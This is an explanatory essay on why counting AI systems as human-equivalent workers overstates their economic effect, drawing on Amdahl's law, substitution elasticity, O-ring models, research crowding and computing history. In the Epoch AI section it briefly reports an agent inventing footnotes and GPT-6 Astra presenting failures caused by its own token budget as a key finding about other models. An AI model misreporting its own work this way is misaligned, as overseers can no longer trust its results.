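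If AI does 80% of a 40-hour job 100 times faster and can't help with the rest, 32 hours of work shrink to about 19 minutes and the other eight hours don't change. The job now takes 8.3 hours, which is 4.8 times faster. A forecaster who tested only the automated tasks would count the system as 100 people.

Even an infinitely fast system could not speed up this job more than fivefold. Doing the automated tasks 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise the speed-up only from 4.8 to 4.98. If the system stayed 100 times faster but could also do half of the remaining tasks, the speed-up would be 9.2.

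If someone has to spend four hours checking the machine's work, the job takes 12.3 hours and the speed-up falls to 3.2.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Amdahl's law assumes that the job always needs its eight hours of other work. But doing more of one kind of work can often reduce the need for another. A salesperson who can send 100 times as many personal letters may need to make fewer phone calls.

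Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising employer raises the ratio of one input to another when the first input's relative price falls by 1%. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, the employer uses about 0.5% more AI work per hour of human work when σ is 0.5, and about 2% more when σ is 2.

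The standard formula that keeps this elasticity constant is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With A for AI work, H for human work and the same 80:20 weights, it is

output = (0.8 × A^ρ + 0.2 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

This is the generalised mean again, with ρ in place of p. The arithmetic mean corresponds to an infinite elasticity, the geometric mean to 1, the harmonic mean to 0.5 and the minimum to 0. A forecaster who chooses how to average a capability profile is therefore also choosing an elasticity, intentionally or not. The savant system with scores of 100, 50, 0.5 and 0.1 counts as one person if the elasticity σ is about 0.74.

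The table keeps human work at 1 and increases AI work from a starting level of 1, where output is also 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 625 |
| 1 | 40 | no limit |
| 2 | 67 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the results match Amdahl's law. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.8 the ceiling is so high that it might not matter for decades. Two forecasters can therefore agree that human work is a bottleneck and still expect very different results because they assume different elasticities.

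Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and ordinary machinery mostly fall below 1, but AI may be different because ordinary machinery cannot write or plan. The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. For example, if a contract needs a particular manager's signature this afternoon, more drafting cannot replace it, but the company may change that rule within five years.

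### O-rings and weak links

Amdahl's law is about time, but a job can also fail because someone did one part of it badly. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the type of rubber seal that failed before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. In his model, a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that survives their task, and these shares multiply. If ten workers each preserve 99% of the value, 90% is left, but if each preserves 90%, 35% is left. With nine workers at 99% and one at 50%, the result is 46%.

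Quantity can't make up for quality in this model, since two careless surgeons don't add up to one careful one. Counting a system as more people because it produces more treats quantity and quality as interchangeable.

Kremer's model also implies that good work in one task raises the value of good work in the others. If nine of ten tasks each preserve 90% of a product's value, improving the tenth from 80% to 90% adds about 4% of the product's full value. If the nine tasks preserve 99% each, the same improvement adds about 9%. So when AI gets very good at most of a job, a person who does the rest well becomes more valuable, at least until AI can do that too.

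Some AI benchmarks use a similar rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, whose main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

A mistake is less likely to ruin the work in most workplaces than in a rocket, because colleagues catch mistakes. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and a checker notices nine out of ten failed steps, which the worker repeats once with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98% of the time, which raises the success rate of a ten-step job from 35% to 83%. The model fits best where mistakes stay hidden until the end of the job.

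As models improve, a larger share of their mistakes may be hard to notice. The Decoder reports on a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks, where the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A hurried checker could easily miss those details too.

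The Stanford economist Charles Jones made a related argument about whole economies in 2011 to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A textile factory with modern machines still needs electricity, raw materials, roads and security, and a failure in any of these can cancel out the machines' advantage. Jones called such inputs weak links. He later applied the idea to AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, and they argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth more than the tasks machines do well.

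If weak links matter, most of the benefit from automating a job comes when it is almost fully automated. If AI works 100 times faster than a person, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 4.8 times when AI does 80% of the job, 17 at 95%, 50 at 99% and 100 when it does everything, so automating the last 1% doubles the speed. Someone who saw little benefit at 80% could therefore greatly underestimate the benefit of automating the rest.

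### When people reorganise the work

The best reply to Amdahl's law is that the 20% can shrink. Suppose an accountant spends 20% of the week asking clients for missing receipts. If clients' phones sent in each receipt at purchase, that share might fall to 5% even if AI got no better at persuading clients.

Factories went through a similar change when they adopted electricity. The economic historian Paul David described how many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

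People can also take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this objection to Amdahl in 1988, pointing out that people with faster computers usually solve larger problems. In the 40-hour example, the worker could keep spending eight hours on the human part and let the AI run for the other 32. At 100 times human speed, the AI would do 3,200 hours' worth of the old work, and the week's total would be about 80 times what it was before. This figure is the arithmetic mean of the two speeds, weighted by their shares of the original hours, while Amdahl's 4.8 is the harmonic mean with the same weights.

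The higher figure is right only if the extra work is useful. A weather forecaster can use 100 times as much calculation to divide the map into smaller squares, but a lawyer with one contract to draft does not need 100 versions of it.

Reorganising a job can also reveal new bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If Claude came up with better questions than the hosts, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. People often don't know a bottleneck exists until they reach it, so a forecaster who reduces a job to one activity and predicts when AI will master it will probably expect automation too soon.

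Reorganisation is therefore a good reason not to treat today's 20% as fixed in a forecast for 2035, but it doesn't justify applying a rate from a few tasks to a job that nobody has reorganised yet.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

The same article describes a small test from February 2026 in which an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three of his own tasks. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. The second was to write an article about a set of forecasting results. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Claude Opus 4.5's version still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which is tedious and takes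 him about two hours. One agent failed at copying and pasting, and another transferred the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes.

Epoch AI ran a larger test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but worse when a task required judgement.

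*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff's work. Epoch AI could hand the task over only if a model met all of the criteria, because at 65% somebody still has to find and correct every mistake.

A single error can spoil an otherwise competent piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Getting everything right is much harder than getting most things right. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one independently with the same probability, that probability would have to be 96.6% for the model to meet all 20 half of the time.

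Epoch AI removes tasks from the test as models master them, so the scores are a poor guide to how much of the work AI has already taken over. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing mastered tasks, the score could stay at 65% while people's share of the work shrinks.

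Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) covers the November round mentioned earlier, in which even the leaders of the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short. The sample is narrow, since one research organisation was judging its own kind of work, and the October rule of one attempt without help was harsher than what most new employees face. Still, the models failed at ordinary parts of a job that should suit them better than most, because it consists mostly of reading, writing and programming.

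New models can also complete surprising projects on their own. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few lights into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, and wrote six playable games on its first try. Mollick thinks the model nearly matches experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

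### Expert level on one test, 2.5% on another

AI does much better on GDPval, a test of work tasks that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), it contains around 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. The occupations come from nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that experts compare a person's work with a model's without knowing which is which, and rate one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human level when the test appeared, and GPT-5.2 reached it within months.

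On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 matched a professional on only 2.5% of projects. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 real freelance projects. They came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, The Decoder reports. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's is at least as good.

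A stricter standard probably doesn't explain the gap, since both tests compare AI with professionals and the Remote Labor Index accepts a tie. Project length doesn't explain it either. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

The kind of work is a better explanation. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, floor plans, animations and audio, so an agent has to operate professional software and judge what it sees. The Center for AI Safety considers this agents' weakest skill. The parts of such a project also have to fit together. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, which a grader might have accepted on its own, but the 3D model submitted with it was malformed.

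Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index by mid-2026, compared with 2.5% for the best agent less than eight months earlier. Some of the gain may come from the new set-up, which gave agents over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft. OpenAI has meanwhile moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test, according to IBTimes UK. This gain doesn't show how the model's work compares with a professional's.

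To estimate the effect on a whole business, suppose an agency takes on projects like these, has Fable 5 try each one first, and has a person redo any that fail. Fable 5's 15.8% success rate hardly depends on project length, so it would complete roughly 15.8% of the hours of work as well as 15.8% of the projects. If checking took no time, the agency's staff could handle 1.19 times as many projects. If checking each attempt took 5% of the time a person would need to do the project, they could handle 1.12 times as many. At the earlier success rate of 2.5%, checking would have taken more time than the AI saved.

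Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, while the freelancers earned an average of $600 per project. The true cost is lower because many attempts did not reach the limit.

The agency couldn't save on checking by having another AI do it, at least not with the judge that the Center for AI Safety built. The centre had adjusted the judge to match people's ratings of earlier models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge is still useful for comparing models because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

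Both tests leave out much of what a job involves. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. A freelancer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and perhaps advise against it.

The human-equivalent count also depends on how good the work has to be. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 3,000 text-based tasks from people in the relevant jobs. As of late 2025, AI reached a score of 7, or "minimally sufficient", on about 65% of the tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Its chance of earning a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. A manager who needs notes for an internal meeting might use the first standard, while a law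 firm filing a brief might insist on the second, so they would get different counts from the same system.

### METR's time horizons

To measure a model's ability in human time, METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the human time, with success less likely on longer tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

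A model with a horizon of five hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person five hours, though the model might need only ten minutes. This horizon doesn't make the model equivalent to any particular number of people.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles. The curve gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%, although the 99% figure is an extrapolation.

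The success rate a model needs depends on whether anyone can recognise a failure and let the model try again. A rate of 50% may be enough for a program with good tests, but even 99% may be too low for a tax return whose mistakes stay hidden until an audit.

In January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of the same model, Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes on its newer set of tasks. By May, it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the method now gives little information about how far the strongest models have advanced.

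A model's time horizon in software is also a poor guide to its horizon in other work. Epoch AI reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight, with a screen and a mouse, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. A model with a five-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes on such tasks. An office job that needs both can't have a single time horizon, just as it can't have a single exchange rate. Epoch AI also reports that the shorter horizons were growing about as fast as the longer ones, so the weakness may not last.

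The method doesn't fit freelance work as a whole, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and on the Remote Labor Index they are not. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

### More code, but not as many more releases

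Software developers use AI more heavily than most workers, so their work is a good test of whether gains on some tasks carry over to the whole job. He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other developers usually review before accepting it. Like the commits that rose fivefold at Anthropic, pull requests measure activity, and a developer can double their number by splitting each change in two without adding anything to the program.

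Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases by only 30%. Releases, the versions that developers publish for users, are closer to output than coding activity is.

Amdahl's law can account for the difference. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and doesn't change anything else, releases will rise by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. But we can't confirm this explanation from the figures. Developers may also be starting more projects that they never finish, or putting more into each release, in which case their output would have risen by more than 30%.

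A forecaster would count each developer with AI as 2.8 developers based on the largest increase in coding activity, but as 1.3 based on the increase in releases. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so even the lower count may overstate how much more software people use.

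## Whether many copies add up to many people

In a human-equivalent count, a thousand slow copies of a model equal one copy that works a thousand times as fast. This is fair for translating a million unrelated letters, because each can be translated independently. It is much less fair for research, where what to try next often depends on an earlier result.

### More copies, more speed or better choices

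Suppose a research project needs ten 24-hour experiments, and each result determines what the next experiment should be. Before each experiment, a person needs 100 hours to analyse what is known and prepare the test. Colleagues could take over 90 of those hours, but the other ten are a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one. One person who never slept would finish the project in 1,240 hours.

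A system could count as 1,000 people on a project in three ways. The developer could run 1,000 copies at human speed, or one copy at 1,000 times human speed. One copy could also work at human speed but need only a thousandth of the steps, because it recognises almost at once which experiment will settle the question.

| System | Hours of thinking | Hours of experiments | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
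| One person | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 101 | 240 | 341 |
| One copy at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 240 | 241 |
| One copy that needs a thousandth of the steps | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The thousand copies take two weeks, the fast copy takes ten days, and the copy with the best judgement takes about a day. Extra copies can't shorten the ten-hour chains of reasoning. Speed shortens the chains but not the experiments, and only better choices reduce the number of experiments. Chan and colleagues similarly write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

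The gap depends on the experiments having to run one after another. If the researchers could plan all ten in advance and run them at the same time, the thousand copies would need 35 hours and each of the other two systems would need 25.

A fast copy can also do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but slow copies can't do the same for a fast one. The fast copy needs more computing power for the same amount of work, though. According to Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a developer can trade k³ copies of a model for one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 10, chips that could run 1,000 copies at human speed would instead run one copy at 100 times human speed. This lowers the human-equivalent count from 1,000 to 100 but shortens the project from 341 hours to 250.

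Steinhardt seems to have misapplied this rule. He imagines 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed, and says the same chips could run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed. That is a 25-fold increase in speed, so k is 5, every 125 copies become one, and the chips could run only 14,400 copies at that speed.

### Crowding in research

Economists usually model crowding by raising the number of researchers to a power:

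pace of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A value below 1 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or compete for the same few good problems. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast (the square root of 1,000), so each contributes on average about 3% as much as before. Aschenbrenner forecasts that a million times more research effort would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold. That corresponds to a λ of one sixth, although his forecast also allows for a shortage of chips.

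Crowding makes errors in the count matter less. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could support between 2 million and 200 million researchers, a hundredfold range. With λ at 0.5, the pace of research would vary only tenfold across that range.

The jump in pace would also fade, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The equation that Chan and colleagues use for software progress includes both effects:

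dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The growth rate of AI software quality is E^λ ÷ A^β, where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes software improve about 32 times as fast at first. Growth returns to its old rate once the software is about 32 times as good.

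Progress could keep accelerating if better software let more AI researchers run on the same chips. If labour grows in proportion to software quality, A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is greater than β. A λ of 0.5 would therefore still allow an explosion if β were below 0.5.

The empirical estimates that Chan and colleagues use show no crowding. Across three areas of AI research, the estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values and no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 also implies that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers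 may have come from chips. The estimates also use published researchers as a stand-in for research labour. For one of the three areas, the 90% interval for the ratio of λ to β runs from 0.38 to 2.7, a range that includes both rapidly fading progress and an explosion.

### Trammell's ceiling

Any fixed positive λ implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

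His argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least do everything twice and get twice the goods. But two research teams that do the same work get one idea, and the second copy of it is nearly worthless. More researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

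Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as an accurate simulator of the robot factory or Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If current tools allow 100,000 researchers to work usefully on a problem, a developer with 100 million makes no more progress than one with 100,000. With λ at 0.5, the larger workforce would instead be about 32 times as fast.

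The long-run outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows. The ceiling then makes no difference, and the usual models still apply.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research labour grows. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

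This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion. Forethought found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research workforce was growing. In its model, that is enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI systems do all the research. Trammell accepts that such evidence is informative, but it no longer settles the question. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually limited technology more than a lack of ways to use them, so we can learn little from the past about how high the ceiling is.

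Part of the ceiling comes from steps that must be done in sequence. With more chips, a developer can run more experiments at once, but shortening any one of them requires a technical advance such as faster chips. Training is probably the longest step. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, so a developer could complete at most four such runs one after another in a year. They note that developers can keep improving a model after its main training, which may avoid some of the wait.

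The other part comes from coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions deserve more effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the software engineering rule that communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members, and a team of 1,000 has almost 500,000.

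Suppose every pair of people in a team has to talk for one minute a week. In a team of 1,200 people with 40-hour weeks, everyone spends half the week talking, and the team does as much work as 600 people who never talk. In a team of 2,400, talking fills the whole week. Real organisations avoid this with managers, written reports and separate departments, but then some people don't know what others have found.

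Trammell acknowledges that copies of a model should be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same parameters and information, and can share code and experiment records without years of training. If each pair needed one second of coordination instead of one minute, the best team size would rise from 1,200 to 72,000. Trammell expects a large one-time jump of this kind when AI systems replace human researchers, but a workforce that keeps multiplying would eventually reach the higher limit too.

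He also lists ways for AI to speed up research without adding researchers. Each copy may become more intelligent and develop better judgement about what to study much faster than people can. Copies presumably won't leave to start a competitor, and some growth models suggest this would help progress a great deal.

Some ceiling on the number of useful researchers is hard to deny, since nobody thinks a billion engineers could redesign a factory in a second. The height of that ceiling matters more, and Trammell says there is hardly any research on it. A ceiling of 10 million would not affect a forecast based on 7 million researchers, but it would make most of a count of 200 million irrelevant.

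### When every copy makes the same mistake

Even well-coordinated copies may add little if they all think alike. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current AI systems. He writes that if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would still be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

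Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlated opinions are worth. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand opinions carry as much information as five independent ones. A million would also be worth only five, because the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. If the correlation were 0.01, a thousand opinions would be worth 91.

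Majority votes have the same problem. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and 30% of them contain a trap that every copy falls into. On the rest, each copy is right 80% of the time, and the copies' mistakes are independent. One copy gets 56% of all the questions right. A majority vote among a thousand copies gets nearly every question without a trap right and every question with a trap wrong, so it scores about 70%. If each copy were still right 56% of the time but all their mistakes were independent, the vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Adding one careful person who notices the traps could help more than adding another million copies.

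Developers can make copies differ by having each one choose some of its words at random. This works best when several answers each have a reasonable chance of coming up. It does little about a mistake that the model is very likely to make each time. Using models from different companies may help more, provided they haven't learned the same errors from the same sources.

Correlation is less of a problem when each copy has its own task. A thousand copies can still process a thousand contracts, but if they misread a certain type of clause, they will misread it in every contract that has one. A thousand lawyers would also make mistakes, though mostly different ones, so no single misunderstanding would affect every client. But once the developer has corrected a mistake in one copy, it can make the same correction in all the others.

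Trammell thinks copies won't always be so alike. Developers can change a neural network far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so with enough investment a team of AI systems could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size.

### 2,500 years of learning in a day

Copies of a model can also share what they learn. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt describes copies that each learn from their own conversations and send the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which averages the changes and applies them to every copy. Steinhardt expects that a developer in 2030 could have a million copies learning this way at human speed, which would add up to roughly 2,500 years of learning each day. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime.

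Steinhardt counts years of round-the-clock learning, so 2,500 of them a day would match the study time of about 4 million full-time students. A million people who each study French for one day put in more than 2,500 years between them, but they learn less French than one person who studies it for two years, because they all cover the same first lesson. A person who keeps studying can use what they already know to understand harder material, notice gaps in their knowledge and decide what to learn next. A model that learns from its users gets whatever lessons they provide. People mostly ask for help with things they expect a model to do well, so it may get the least practice at the tasks it most needs to improve on.

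Parallel learning works very well when the lessons don't depend on one another. A million copies that each see a different rare fault in a washing machine could together learn more about faults in a day than any repairer ever has. But if a skill takes 500 lessons that build on one another, the number of copies matters less than how often the server combines their changes. With one update a day, the skill takes 500 days to learn, and with one an hour it takes about three weeks. Steinhardt expects little loss from learning in parallel as long as each update uses less than a critical amount of data, which implies that beyond this amount, each additional copy adds less to what the model learns.

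Developers could do what the 2,500-year figure describes, but so far they have mostly kept a model's parameters fixed between releases.

Steinhardt's larger figure is 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Doing that much work in the same time would take about 40 million people working full time, at 2,000 hours a year, which is close to the entire workforce of Germany. This is a reasonable estimate of how much the copies could do when writing separate pieces of software or checking separate proofs.

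The count is misleading for a long project. Running round the clock at five times human speed, each copy can do 8,760 hours of a person's work in 2.4 months, which is a little over four years of full-time work. If a project takes a person ten years because every step depends on the last, none of the 1.8 million copies will get even halfway in that time. Steinhardt himself expects the greatest effect on work that people can divide into reliable parts or check automatically. His best example is mathematics, where copies can work on thousands of open problems at once.

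### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

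Running without a break, 30,000 agents work as many hours as about 126,000 full-time employees. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 human researchers, as many as Epoch AI counted at all the leading laboratories combined, adding 126,000 equally good ones would make research 3.7 times as fast with λ at 0.5.

Anthropic's estimate of the actual effect is far lower, although it comes from earlier in the year and concerns the model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as saying that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, as in the title, the required gain would be about 40-fold.

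Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this is much too pessimistic. It guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers' work about five times as fast, and it puts the figure at around eight times in the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The earlier figure corresponds to a λ of 0.19, Redwood's to 0.43 and the AI Futures Project's to 0.33. If these values still held when researchers worked a thousand times as fast, progress would be about 4, 20 or 10 times as fast, respectively. All three figures are for making researchers faster. Adding more researchers would probably help less, because speed also shortens steps that have to be done one after another.

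Crowding is only one possible reason for the gap between the number of agents and their effect. An agent may do less useful work in an hour than a researcher does. Many of the 30,000 agents may also have been idle. If they waited for people 80% of the time, as Claude did in interactive sessions, they put in the hours of only about 25,000 employees, and the same formula predicts a pace 1.9 times as fast. People may also be unable to review the agents' work fast enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A shortage of chips for experiments would also limit what the agents could do.

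The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Trammell suggests an experiment that could at least measure crowding. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They could then see at what group size additional agents start to repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination software.

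## What a measure of economic output would have to capture

Computers had a savant profile long before language models did. They surpassed people at arithmetic and data storage decades ago, but could do almost nothing else that an office needed. If economic value followed a human-equivalent count, they should have made the economy grow extremely fast.

### A trillion clerks for each worker

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 150 years of calculating machines with people working by hand. It sets the speed of hand calculation at 1, roughly that of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. By 2006, computers were about 2 trillion times as fast, and the cost of a calculation relative to wages had fallen by a factor of 73 trillion.

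Nordhaus also estimated how much of this power American workers had. For each hour worked in 1900, the available machines matched about 0.001 people calculating by hand. They matched about one person by the middle of the century and about a trillion by 2005. Measured by memory instead, the median computer of 2000 to 2006 equaled about 5 billion people. It had 16 billion bits of fast memory, while Nordhaus allows about 3 bits, or one digit, for a person calculating by hand.

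Output grew much more slowly than this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth*, American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew 2.5% a year between 1995 and 2007, which was a good period for productivity. Even at that rate, it would have less than quadrupled from 1950 to 2005.

The timing of productivity growth doesn't match that of progress in computing either. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the economist Edward Denison's estimates, given in Reed College's *Case of the Day*, it fell from 1.66% a year to 0.08% a year in 1973–1982. The 1970s were also the slowest post-war decade for computing, but the price of computing power still fell by about 22% a year. Productivity growth slowed again in many countries after the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first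 century progress in computing*, found that computing costs kept falling at their old pace for about another decade.

Computers may still have been worth a lot. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that US output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries and might have slowed without computers. But a forecaster who knew only that computing power would rise a trillionfold could not have predicted any of these growth rates.

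Nordhaus's explanation is that the value of one more calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that falling prices made it profitable to use computers for tasks with smaller and smaller returns. For example, a navy in 1945 might have paid a great deal for a table of shell trajectories, which took far less arithmetic than a laptop now uses to play a video worth little to its owner.

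### Twenty-five machines from 1700

One back-of-the-envelope estimate puts the work that machines already do at about 100 billion worker-equivalents, compared with about 4 billion human workers. A worker-equivalent is the amount of work an average worker in 1700 could do in a year. By this estimate, people do 4% of the world's work.

The estimate implies that each of today's workers, with machines, does the work of 26 people in 1700. It also assumes that total work grew 16-fold between 1900 and 2020 while human labour grew 2.5-fold, so work per person rose 6.4-fold. Work per person would then have to have risen fourfold between 1700 and 1900. In Angus Maddison's widely used historical estimates, world output per person only about doubled in those two centuries. Using that figure instead would bring the total down to about 50 billion.

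More seriously, this method credits machines with the whole increase in output per worker, though some of it came from schooling, better seeds, medicine and trade. The unit also can't be applied to new products, since no number of workers from 1700 could have made a dose of penicillin.

Machines amount to about 25 worker-equivalents per person if measured by output, and a trillion if measured by arithmetic. Even 25 per person did not leave people without jobs, because people also wanted more work done.

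### Baumol's cost disease

Playing a Haydn string quartet still takes four musicians and about as much time as it did in 1800. Factory workers have become far more productive since then, and their wages have risen. Concert halls have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so a concert has become more expensive relative to a shirt. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and it became known as Baumol's cost disease.

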